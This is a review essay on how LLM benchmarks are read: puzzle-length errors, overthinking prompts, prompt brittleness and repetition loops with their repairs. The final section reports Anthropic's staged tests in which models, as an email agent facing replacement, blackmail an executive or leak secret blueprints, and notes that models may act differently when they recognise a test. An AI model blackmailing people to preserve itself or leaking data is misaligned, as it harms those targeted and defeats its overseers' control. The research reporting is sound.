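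In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) ran a more controlled version of the Tower of Hanoi test. They always used ten disks and asked for only the first *c* moves, so the answer grew longer while the puzzle stayed the same. They shuffled the disks' labels to rule out memorised solutions, and told the model to choose each disk by the position of the last 1 in the move number, written in binary. Move 12, for example, is 1100, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all became less accurate as *c* grew, although they only had to apply the rule they were given.

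Their explanation is that a model's attention, the mechanism that weighs which earlier tokens matter, is always slightly off. These small errors add up over a long text until the wrong token wins. They derive this formula for accuracy:

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one, and γ and Γ are the incomplete and ordinary gamma functions. With q = 2 the formula reduces to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. If each move instead had a fixed chance of error, set to give the same 63% at 100 moves, accuracy would fall much more gradually, from 80% at 50 moves to 40% at 200. Raju and Netrapalli found that a fixed chance of error did not fit their data well.

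The formula's good fit doesn't prove the mechanism, because a variant with uncorrelated errors fits about as well. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the prompt prescribed a method. Even so, the experiment weakens the case for calling the failure a "collapse of reasoning". A model that can't reliably write out a few hundred moves by a given rule still has a real limitation.

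*LEAD* (2026) describes a design that separates these errors further. The prompt supplies the best strategy, and the model writes both the move and the resulting position at every step, so a checker can tell whether the model chose a bad move or lost track of the position. In another condition, the model sees only the current position and makes one move, with no history. If it is 99.9% reliable on single moves, it should complete all 1,023 moves of a ten-disk puzzle about 36% of the time. If it succeeds far less often in one long reply, the long reply is causing some of the failures. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows how much a system can gain when its designers concentrate on eliminating every error. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. This result reflects the whole system, since an error rate of one in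 1,000 moves would have ended the attempt almost at once.

### Later models on the same puzzles

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They used nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. The models did well on small versions, but beyond a certain size, which varied by puzzle, their accuracy fell abruptly, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning didn't reliably improve accuracy. The pattern in Apple's study therefore also appeared in newer models, though developers have since replaced most of these too.

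The interpretation is less convincing. Utsho and colleagues expected a model that truly follows an algorithm to get worse gradually, so they took an abrupt fall in scores as a sign of pattern matching. But their paper gives the chance of success as roughly *p* to the power of the number of moves, where *p* is the chance of getting each move right. If *p* stays at 99%, Tower of Hanoi scores fall from 73% at five disks to 8% at eight, with no change in how the model works. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so almost any small error rate produces an abrupt fall when scores are plotted against the number of disks.

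Strict automatic checkers can also contain errors. The rules of Checker Jumping allow a jump only over a piece of the opposite colour, but the published checker accepts a jump over any piece, which favours the models.

### Prompts that tempt a model to keep thinking

Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), at the software company ServiceNow, built *DNR Bench* ("Don't Reason Bench") from 150 prompts that call for short answers, unlike the puzzles, which call for long ones. They wrote sample prompts by hand, tested them on several models to see which failures resulted, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without long reasoning, write more in the same style. Fifty of the prompts are unanswerable, and each of the four other categories has 25.

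| Category | What the prompt does | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary reference | Cites a document that doesn't exist | Saying so |
| Indifferent | Describes a hard problem, then asks something trivial | Answering only the question asked |
| Math | Contains contradictory numbers | Pointing out the contradiction |
| Redundant | Buries a needless question in detail | Saying that it needs no answer |
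| Unanswerable | Leaves out the necessary information | Saying that nobody can tell |

In one mathematics prompt, 60% of 200 mL of milk goes into a batter and the rest is split equally between frosting and glaze. Each should get 40 mL, but the prompt has the frosting using 70 mL. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output identified the conflict early, then wrote more than 29,000 tokens trying to resolve it. Another prompt gives an address and a musical tempo and asks for the colour of some stage curtains. This prompt contains no long calculation, but the 14-billion-parameter version of the same model still repeated one block of guesses, in ordinary words, 120 times.

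The main result is that reasoning models wrote up to 70 times more tokens than necessary, where "necessary" means the number that GPT-4o used. This is an odd standard because GPT-4o got only 16% of the mathematics prompts and 42% of the unanswerable ones right, so its token count often doesn't show how many tokens a correct answer needs.

Length also affects the accuracy scores, because the main results cover only what a model achieved within 1,000 tokens. The table combines the five categories, weighting each by its number of prompts. The instructions tell the model, among other things, not to answer a question that has no answer.

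| Model | Prompt alone | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 40% | 62% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 49% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 1% | 3% |

With the instructions and no token cap, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini both beat GPT-4o on average. Nearly all of o3-mini's failures in the right-hand column therefore come from the 1,000-token cap rather than an inability to recognise the trick.

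Whether length alone is a failure depends on the use. A customer who pays by the token or waits for a reply can fairly complain about 5,000 tokens used on a trick question, and a benchmark can reasonably set a token budget. But a slow correct answer, a wrong answer, and a loop that never reaches an answer are different faults, and a single score under a token cap doesn't distinguish them.

Bamgbose and colleagues argue that too much reasoning also makes answers worse, citing their finding that longer replies are less often correct. Harder prompts would produce the same correlation, since they lead to both longer replies and more errors. Their tests of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which let the user set the amount of reasoning, are more informative. Across all 150 prompts, gpt-oss-120b scored 41% at high effort, 37% at medium and 39% at low. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 28%, 30% and 30%. If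 overthinking caused the errors, reducing the effort should have raised the scores, but they barely changed.

Instructions aren't a neutral change either, because they reveal much of the trick. They also caused new errors. GPT-4o's score on the indifferent prompts fell from 84% to 8% because it stopped answering the final question.

### Rewording, typos and scoring rules

Changes to puzzle sizes and token caps are large, but critics of benchmarks worry more about small changes, such as a reworded question or a stray space. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, mostly at Meta, 2026) measured the effect of small changes by altering questions in several popular benchmarks without changing the right answers. A judge model flagged only five of 2,400 altered questions as having lost information needed for the answer, and human experts mostly agreed with it.

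The table shows selected results on six multiple-choice tests. For each kind of change, it gives the average loss in percentage points under the most harmful version.

| Model | Typos, spacing, split words | Padding around the prompt | Added text, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
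| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to about 21%, matches the smallest Llama model's result when extra spaces, quotation marks or blank lines surround the prompt. Ordinary rewording of the questions had almost no harmful effect, except on GPT-5. Typos did more harm, but the default setting gives each word a 50% chance of containing one, which is a higher rate than most people produce when typing.

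A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. This figure can overstate the problem for claims about which model is more susceptible, because a ranking counts as changed even if only two neighbouring models swap places, which leaves its Spearman correlation with the original at 0.94. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation had similarly small effects, with average correlations between 0.87 and 0.96. Padding with quotation marks or blank lines was more disruptive, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 when the prompt contained no worked examples.

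Romanou and colleagues also divide the variance in a model's right and wrong answers into a part due to the questions and a part due to their form. They define brittleness as the second part's share of the total, and it reaches about half for most of the open models. Brittleness can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model always gets 70 of 100 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and gets the other 20 right in half of their versions. Its brittleness is 0.05/0.16, or 31%. If it then learns the 10 it used to miss, its brittleness becomes 0.05/0.09, or 56%, although the same 20 questions are unstable. The researchers ran each version only once, so some of the instability may be random variation, and they describe their figure as an upper limit for that reason.

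Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 differently worded templates, and scored the results in two ways. The older method, for multiple-choice questions, calculates the probability the model assigns to each option and counts the most probable one as its answer, without having the model write one. In the newer method, the model answers freely and a second model judges whether the answer matches the key.

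On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2 9B scored from 25% to 90% under the old scoring method, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points, compared with half a point when the judge scored the answers. For four open models, the judge raised the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. Consistent rankings don't always require the judge. On a mathematics benchmark whose conventional scoring program recognises equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 with or without the judge. Human raters checked a sample of answers and largely agreed with the judge.

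Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts may be more an artefact of scoring than a flaw in the models. Their data support this for average scores, but less well for individual questions. Human raters reached the same verdict under all 12 templates on 73% of the questions, but on only 52% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model always picked its most likely token, so random sampling doesn't explain why the other verdicts changed. Some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the average hardly moves. Rankings of the four open models on GPQA weren't very stable either, with a correlation of 0.50 between templates even when the judge scored the answers.

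The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. *Flaw or Artifact?* tested reworded versions of clean prompts, and *Brittlebench* also found that paraphrasing lowers most models' scores very little. The large drops in *Brittlebench* come from damaged or padded text, which *Flaw or Artifact?* did not test. *Brittlebench* also reports the worst version of each change, whereas *Flaw or Artifact?* reports the spread over all templates, which will always make models look more stable.

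Scoring may still explain part of the losses in *Brittlebench*, where the models had to reply with the letter of an option. A few stray quotation marks could easily make a small model reply in an unexpected form, but they seem unlikely to erase a fifth of a model's knowledge. Having people or a judge reread the same replies would show how often the replies took an unexpected form.

### Telling inability, refusal and scoring error apart

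A failed item can mean that the model couldn't do the task, that it stopped before finishing, or that the scorer misread a good answer. Different changes to the test's format distinguish between these explanations.

| Change | What the result would indicate |
|---|---|
| Find the first wrong step in the existing replies | An illegal or incorrect step points to inability. Correct steps followed by a stop point to refusal or a token limit. |
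| Say that the full answer fits within the limit and is required | If the model now finishes, it had been choosing to stop. |
| Ask for a few steps from a given position | If the model fails here too, it can't do the steps. If it succeeds, the length of the task is the problem. |
| Ask for a program or a general rule | Success shows that the model knows the method, but not that it can carry it out. |
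| Score the same replies by another rule and have people read the disagreements | If the failures disappear, the first rule was wrong. |
| Run every item through a solver | An item without a valid answer can't count as a failure to solve it. |

The rescoring and the solver check should come first because they need no new replies from the model. The results of changing the prompt are harder to interpret, because an added instruction may give away the answer, as in *DNR Bench*, and asking for a program replaces the original task with a programming task.

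LoopBench's long divisions are easy to test in shorter pieces, because each new digit depends only on the current remainder. A researcher could give a model the remainder it should have after 300 digits of 1 ÷ 13,631 and ask for the next ten digits. If the model gets those right but loops when it writes all 350, the failure comes from the length of the output rather than from difficulty with division.

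## What causes looping and whether repairs carry over to other prompts

If LoopBench measures a general weakness, its loops should share a cause with loops elsewhere, and a repair that works on one kind should help with the other. For example, a model that loops on long division because the output is long might also loop in a long proof or program, or the problem might be specific to digits. Researchers can look for the cause of the loops and check whether it also operates on ordinary prompts. They can also repair a model with one set of prompts and see whether it loops less on prompts not used in the repair.

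Whether a repair carries over to other prompts does not settle whether the loops share a cause. A repair may carry over only because it suppresses all repetition, as aspirin lowers fevers that have different causes. Even if the loops do share a cause, a repair may fail to carry over because it was too narrow.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, introduced a way to test whether a model's failures on challenge datasets, the failure-inducing benchmarks of the time, can be repaired. They started with a model that did well on an ordinary dataset and badly on a challenge dataset. They trained it a little more (fine-tuning) on challenge examples, sometimes as few as 100, and then tested it on new examples from both datasets. They distinguished three outcomes.

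| Outcome | Challenge score | Original score | What it suggests | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises to about the original level | Holds | The original training data lacked variety | Statements with "and true is true" added |
| 2 | Hardly changes | Holds | The model has a deeper weakness | Misspelled words |
| 3 | Usually rises | Falls | The two datasets conflict in some systematic way | Comparisons of numbers |

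The examples all come from natural language inference. One model closed more than 90% of its performance gap on sentences containing "and true is true" after training on 100 such examples, equal to less than 0.03% of its original training data. Misspellings stayed hard even for a version of that model that processed individual letters.

The number comparisons show how a repair can expose a flaw in the benchmark. One model closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples, but it is unlikely to have learned algebra from so few. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules scored above 80% on this dataset. For example, 35% of the statements contained "more than" or "less than", and the correct label for 95% of those was "neutral". The model probably learned rules like these, which lowered its score on the original test.

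Something similar happened with Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test that adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. Training on 400 examples closed more than 60% of the gap, probably because the model learned to ignore the last sentence. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports the same trade-off for questions about tables, where training on altered examples raised scores on such examples but lowered scores on the original tests. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) discusses the possibility that such training overfits a model to quirks of the challenge set.

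The original failure is still real under outcome 1, because users who write sentences of that kind will get wrong answers until someone retrains the model. Outcome 2 is weaker evidence than it seems, because another training method might have worked.

To check whether a repair for looping carries over, researchers could train a model on some LoopBench items and test it on other LoopBench items, ordinary mathematics problems, and tasks where repetition is correct. If the loops disappeared only on LoopBench, the model would have learned something specific to LoopBench. Duan and colleagues didn't retrain any models, so the available evidence comes from other teams' repairs on other prompts.

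### Looping on ordinary mathematics problems

The AIME problems are a good place to look for looping because they weren't written to cause it. Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025 and collected 20 replies to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. The table shows how often the replies looped at temperature 0. The last column gives the rates Duan and colleagues found on the 30 problems from 2025 at temperature 0.1.

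| Model | Pipis and colleagues, temperature 0 | Duan and colleagues, temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 17% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 10% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% | 17% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | – |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | – |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 10% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% | 17% |

Five of the six models in both columns looped roughly three to four times as often in Pipis and colleagues' tests. Half of the problems are the same, so most of the difference probably comes from the detector and the settings, such as the lack of a repetition penalty in Pipis and colleagues' tests. A standard mathematics test clearly reveals looping at temperature 0 without a penalty, although Duan and colleagues describe looping as a weakness that standard tests often overlook. That result is good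 evidence that these models can loop without LoopBench's odd prompts.

The rates in the table are not evidence that the models loop this often in practice, because looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures and most model providers recommend a temperature high enough to avoid it. The 20 replies to each problem at temperature 0 are also mostly near-copies, so each rate is based on little more than 60 independent results. The larger gaps in the table are still too wide to be chance.

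Results for the six models also provide an independent check on LoopBench's ranking, because the two teams used different detectors. QwQ-32B loops least in both. The AIME rates at temperature 0 and LoopBench's statement loops at temperature 0.1 have a rank correlation of 0.49, which is in the expected direction but is weak evidence with only six models.

Hard problems caused more loops than easy ones, except in the two Phi-4 models. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems in each exam by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then compared the five hardest with the five easiest. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of replies to the hard problems and 13% of replies to the easy ones. The Phi-4 models looped more on the easy problems, where they more often found the answer and then endlessly repeated that they were about to present it. A high loop rate can therefore come from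 failing to stop after finding the answer, as well as from difficulty with the problem.

The main patterns also held in the OpenThinker and R1-Qwen families on GPQA Diamond, so they aren't peculiar to mathematics.

### Whether larger models loop less

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models looped less at low temperature within each family they tested at several sizes. But Duan and colleagues report "no significant correlation between repetition susceptibility and model scale" on LoopBench, and they attribute looping to how models generate text rather than to limited capacity.

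Their own figures don't fit this claim well. At the balanced setting, the total loop rate of the R1-Distill-Qwen models falls from 62% to 56% to 50% as size grows from 7 to 14 to 32 billion parameters. It also falls with size at the conservative setting (92%, 76%, 67%) and the explorative one (19%, 15%, 14%). Most of the fall at the balanced setting is in statement loops. In the Qwen3 family, the total barely changes with size because the two kinds of loop follow opposite trends that roughly cancel out.

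Duan and colleagues compared models from different families, where differences in training can hide the effect of size. They cite R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small model that looped on only 15% of the items. Similarly, in the AIME results, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B looped in 37% of replies, while QwQ-32B, which is the same size, looped in 4%. Size seems to matter for loops in words when other things are equal, but training can matter more.

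Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping. Their main evidence is a comparison between QwQ-32B and two OpenThinker3 models trained on text it had written. If these students had learned their teacher's behaviour perfectly, they would loop about as rarely as it does, but the smaller one looped in 30% of replies and the teacher in 4%. The comparison has only one teacher, and both students are much smaller than it, so the effects of size and training are hard to separate.

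### How a hard step leads to repetition

Pipis and colleagues prove a simple result about how such errors could cause loops. Suppose that at a certain point in the training text, the writer repeats something with probability p and otherwise takes a real next step. The right step depends on the context, but the student can't tell it apart from n − 1 others that are right in other contexts. Training sets the student's probabilities, q<sub>0</sub> for repeating and q<sub>1</sub> to q<sub>n</sub> for the steps, to minimise the average loss

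ℓ = −p log q<sub>0</sub> − ((1 − p)/n) × (log q<sub>1</sub> + … + log q<sub>n</sub>)

The probabilities must add up to 1, and under that condition the minimum is at

q<sub>0</sub> = p and q<sub>i</sub> = (1 − p)/n for each step i.

The student learns how often to repeat but splits the remaining probability among the steps it confuses. If the teacher repeats 30% of the time and moves forward 70% of the time, greedy decoding from the teacher always moves forward. A student that confuses two steps gives each 35%, so it also moves forward, though it may choose the wrong step. A student that confuses three steps gives each about 23%, so repeating becomes the most likely option and greedy decoding repeats every time.

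Temperature T changes each probability q to a value proportional to q<sup>1/T</sup>. For a student that confuses five steps, the result is as follows.

| Temperature | Chance of repeating at each attempt | Average repeats before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 9 |
| 0 | 100% | Never moves on |

A higher temperature gets the student moving, but when it does move, it still picks the right step only one time in five.

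To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on a path-finding task. A start point leads to a hub, and five arms run from the hub to separate end points, one of which is the goal. The prompt lists all the connections. Every point except the hub has only one way forward, so choosing the right arm is the only hard step. The two million training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3.

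At temperature 0, the model mostly went back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal 5% of the time, compared with 20% for picking an arm at random. At temperature 0.2, it returned from the hub to the start about 6 times per walk, not far from the 9 in the table. With shorter arms, the model learned to choose the right one and almost never looped.

In a variant of the experiment, the training walks sometimes entered a wrong arm and came back. At temperature 1, the model trained on these walks reached the goal 72% of the time, but its walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Pipis and colleagues therefore call raising the temperature a stopgap that breaks the loop without correcting the learning error. Similarly, smaller reasoning models write longer replies than larger ones even at temperatures where looping is rare.

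Loops also appeared when no step was hard. In another experiment, the training walks took an arm at random and went back to the start if it was wrong. The model learned nearly equal probabilities for the five arms, but its slight preferences persisted from one visit to the next. At temperature 0 it kept trying the same arm, about 12 times on average, and reached the goal in 44% of walks. At higher temperatures it succeeded about 99% of the time. The loops disappeared when the training walks slightly favoured untried arms.

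Each repetition of a loop can make another more likely. When Pipis and colleagues made one in 1,000 training walks an endless loop, the model's probability of jumping back increased each time it did so, and the average number of returns at temperature 0.2 rose from 6 to 34.

The team later corrected a programming error in these experiments and retrained the models. The correction weakened some secondary findings, including the one about how strongly loops reinforce themselves in the random-arm experiment, but the main conclusions held.

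### From the path-finding task to real models

The path-finding model is far simpler than a reasoning model, so Pipis and colleagues also examined two of OpenThinker3-1.5B's loops on AIME problems. In one, the model had to pair up twelve letters into words, and it kept restating that each word has its letters in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the reply just before the final loop and had the student and teacher continue from there. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. When continuations were sampled at temperature 0.7, GPT-5 judged that 1 of the student's 50 and 34 of the teacher's 50 contained a useful insight. These results fit the idea that the student repeats an easy step instead of taking a hard one.

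In the other problem, the student repeated the same mistake several times, recovered, and then got stuck checking a short list of sums. When the teacher took over at the earlier mistake, it corrected the mistake every time. When it took over where the student got stuck, after pages of confused working, all five of its greedy continuations looped too. Confused text can therefore make even a better model loop, though two examples don't show how common this is.

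The account also fits much of LoopBench. A model that has lost track of a square root can't tell which of ten digits comes next, so each gets at most about a tenth of the probability not assigned to continuing a repeated pattern. Continuing the pattern then becomes the most likely choice once its probability exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. An unsolvable puzzle has no right step except saying that it has no solution. But if larger Qwen3 models are better at arithmetic, they should produce fewer numerical loops, and on LoopBench they produce more.

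### LoopBench's account of attention and early warnings

Duan and colleagues studied two models, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B, as they looped. They grouped the models' sentences by their internal representations and found that the models began returning to the same few groups before they repeated any exact words. Just before a statement loop began, words such as "But" and "Wait" became more frequent and received more attention. Once repetition started, the models gave each next token a probability close to 1.

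Duan and colleagues attribute this persistence to "V-shaped" attention, in which a model attends mostly to the beginning of the text and to the last hundred or so tokens. When those recent tokens are all repetition, the model has little else to base its next token on. This agrees with the self-reinforcement that Pipis and colleagues observed. The attention pattern may help explain why loops last, but it doesn't explain why they start. The same pattern occurs in normal writing, and Duan and colleagues didn't test whether altering it stops the loops.

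Their explanation of how numerical loops start is weaker. They write that long calculations fill the recent text with repeating decimals, and their example is a square root that continues 0.0000…. But those zeros are correct if the number is a perfect square, such as 99980001.

The team also built an early warning for statement loops. A simple classifier gives each sentence i a score x<sub>i</sub>, which is higher when the model's internal state resembles a loop. A running total then accumulates the evidence:

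S<sub>i</sub> = max(0, S<sub>i−1</sub> + x<sub>i</sub> − r)

Here r is the average score in replies that don't loop. The alarm goes off when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row, so one odd sentence can't trigger it.

Across eight models, the alarm caught between 64% and 76% of statement loops before they began, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It also went off in 24% to 34% of replies that never looped. Where loops are rare, most alarms would therefore be false, although Duan and colleagues describe the false-alarm rate as low. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the alarm caught 74% of loops and had a false-alarm rate of 24%. On SuperGPQA, 6% of this model's replies at the balanced setting ended in statement loops. At those rates, 1,000 such replies would produce about 44 correct alarms and 226 false ones.

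The false-alarm rate might be lower on ordinary questions, since models often have trouble even in the LoopBench replies that don't loop. Duan and colleagues tested the alarm only on LoopBench, so we don't know whether the same warning signs appear on other prompts.

Duan and colleagues also tried to break loops by inserting the sentence "Conclude now and provide the answer." Given 4,000 more tokens, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then ended its reasoning in 80% of statement loops, and in 88% when they inserted the sentence at the early alarm. Eleven models ended their reasoning in 58% to 80% of numerical loops. One inserted sentence can therefore often end a loop that Duan and colleagues call nearly inescapable. These figures measure only whether the model finished, not whether its answer was right.

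### Repairing loops by editing neurons

The simplest repair is a stronger repetition penalty, but it also suppresses repetition that a task requires. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI asked Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, for a long program in the language Rust. With a penalty of 1.3, at least 20 of 30 programs contained invented or broken code, such as the non-existent command "writable!" in place of "writeln!", which the model had already used. With no penalty or a penalty of 1.15, none did.

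The researchers wanted a more precise repair for loops in long factual lists. For example, when the smallest Gemma 4 model, E2B, listed the 88 constellations, it got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41. The researchers estimated how strongly each neuron (a small unit inside the network) pushed the model towards its repeated text. They tried silencing, reversing or amplifying the most influential neurons, and kept the edits that worked best on eight list prompts. In the 26B model, they switched off three "experts", larger blocks that the model uses selectively.

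They then froze the edits and tested them on six held-out prompts with new random seeds. As a control, they made five random edits of the same type and size in each model.

| Gemma 4 model | Edit | Loops on selection prompts, of 128 | Loops on held-out prompts, of 96 | Held-out loops after random edits, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 | 4.6 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 | 14.6 |
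| 26B | 3 experts | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 | 5.6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 | 8.6 |
| Total | | 51 → 6 | 46 → 12 | 33.4 |

Detected loops fell by 88% on the prompts used to choose the edits and by 74% on the held-out prompts, from 46 to 12 of 384 replies. Random edits left about 33 loops, so some of the drop may be due to chance or to disturbing the network in any way. The chosen edits clearly did better than random ones in E4B and in 31B with thinking on, but not in the 26B model.

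Four of the six held-out prompts were rewordings of prompts that had caused loops before, and every loop in the test came from these four. Neither the original nor the edited models looped on the other two, which asked for the US states and the chemical elements. The test therefore shows that the repair carries over to reworded prompts, but it couldn't show that the repair works on other subjects. When Lazaridis and colleagues allowed for the small number of prompts, the overall reduction in looping was still distinguishable from zero, but the reduction in any single model was not.

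The one-neuron edit in the paper's title shows how selection can make a repair look more effective than it is. Reversing a single neuron in E2B removed all 13 loops on the selection prompts. On the held-out prompts, it removed five of the six loops but caused three new ones, leaving four. The two-neuron edit in the table did better, but E2B then finished only 78% of its replies instead of 91%, and its lists left out more of the correct items.

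The neuron data give little support for a single cause of looping. Lists of the 100 most influential neurons, taken from different loops on the same prompt, overlapped by only about 10% in E4B and 20% in 31B. In 31B, silencing the neurons that ranked high for both of two television series left 9 to 11 of 13 loops, while silencing a separate set for each series removed all 13. If loops in two episode lists depend on partly different neurons in the same model, a loop on a square-root prompt may well depend on others.

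All of these tests capped replies at 1,536 tokens. Lazaridis and colleagues also ran the two larger models on three difficult lists with limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The table shows what happened to 48 replies from each version.

| Model | Loop that the detector caught | Endless self-correction | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, original | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
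| 31B, original | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |

The edits reduced detected loops, but fewer replies finished. Many replies became endless attempts to recall a fact, worded slightly differently each time. In one, the 31B model kept returning to an episode title and at one point wrote "I am looping". This probably happened because an edit against repetition can't supply a title the model hasn't learned. In terms of the path-finding task, the edit made the easy step less likely without making the hard step any easier. The two smaller models didn't have this problem and finished nearly all of their longer replies.

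### Training a model on its own loops

Liquid AI developed Antidoom to stop a loop at the token where it begins. The company runs a model on prompts chosen to provoke loops, finds the first token of the first repeat, and takes up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's predictions. It then trains the model to prefer those alternatives at that position while changing its other predictions as little as possible. In an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B, the tokens that most often started loops included "the", "So", "Alternatively" and "Wait".

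The loop rate of that model fell from 10.2% to 1.4% on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B at temperature 0, it fell from 22.9% to 1%. Both models also scored better on ordinary tests, especially at low temperature. These better scores matter more for the validity of looping tests than the loop rates do, because they suggest that the kind of loop these prompts provoke was also lowering the models' scores on tests not designed to cause loops.

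Liquid AI tested its own method and doesn't say whether it measured looping on prompts separate from those used for training. It also attributes the improvement in scores entirely to the reduction in loops, without a control such as the same amount of training on unrelated tokens. The company acknowledges that too much training often creates new loops, and that a model may need several rounds because other tokens begin to trigger loops after the first round.

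At least one other developer has adopted the method. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, reports using it on all six models, from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. The stated reason is that one looping reply can stall an AI agent's entire task.

In an independent check, Lazaridis and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with Antidoom and tested it on 400 prompts from Liquid AI's collection that they had not used in training. Loops fell from 181 to 0 by Liquid AI's detector, and from 74 to 0 by the EdgeRunner detector, which is based on somewhat different patterns. Both results show that the repair carries over to new prompts of the same kind.

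Fewer of the replies were complete than one would expect from these figures. Of the 181 that had looped, 68 now finished and 113 still reached the 4,000-token limit. Some of the 113 may have been making progress, since 4,000 tokens is short for a reasoning model.

The check also casts doubt on how far removing loops explains better test scores. After Antidoom, the model's GSM8K score rose from 88.2% to 89.8%. An edit to 100 neurons in the same model left 104 loops on the 400 prompts but raised the GSM8K score to 95.2%. When the team ran the full Antidoom training instead of stopping early, the GSM8K score dropped to 15.4% and 26 loops remained.

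On Gemma 4 E4B, Antidoom made no net difference. The model looped on 18 of 96 held-out list replies both before and after the training, as four loops disappeared and four new ones appeared. Lazaridis and colleagues point out that the method had produced only about 2,000 training examples from this model, versus 20,000 from Qwen3.5-4B. But those examples probably came mainly from reasoning about mathematics and code, while the test used lists of episodes, constellations and Pokémon. The three-neuron edit, which the team had chosen using similar lists, cut the loops on the same prompts from 18 to 2.

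## Staged scenarios that elicit harmful behaviour

Some researchers stage a scene in which a model can do something harmful, such as blackmail an executive, and count how often it does so. The model has other options, and its choice may depend on how it interprets the situation. That interpretation matters much more here than when a model loops on a square root, where it hardly matters.

Language models learn from a lot of fiction, so a model may continue a scene full of secrets and deadlines the way a thriller would. It may also produce the behaviour that the prompt suggests the tester hopes to see. Either would push the failure rate above what it would be in a real company. A model that recognises a test may instead behave better than usual, which would make the rate too low. Because these errors run in opposite directions, readers can't correct for them by discounting every alarming result.

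### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

The best-known scenarios of this kind come from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025. The paper tested 16 models from several developers as agents, which write replies and also take actions such as sending emails.

In the main scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI system that oversees email at a fictional company and can send messages without human approval. Its system prompt, the standing instructions from the operator, gives it the primary goal of serving American interests. Alex learns from the company's emails that the new management prefers a global approach. It also learns that later that day an executive called Kyle Johnson will replace it with a system that shares this preference, and that Kyle, who is married, is having an affair.

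The researchers then tried to make blackmail look like the only way to protect the goal, so that misbehaviour would take one form they could count. The emails imply that colleagues have already tried to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the rest of the board are out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agree with him. The researchers also rewrote the prompts repeatedly until two of Anthropic's own models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, misbehaved more often.

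The table shows results for three versions, with 100 runs per model in each. In the second, Alex has no assigned goal and its replacement has the same priorities. The third is set at a defence contractor. Alex faces no threat of replacement, but a supposed competitor that shares its goal asks for secret blueprints.

| Model | Blackmail, goal conflict and threat | Blackmail, threat only | Leaking blueprints, goal conflict only |
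|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
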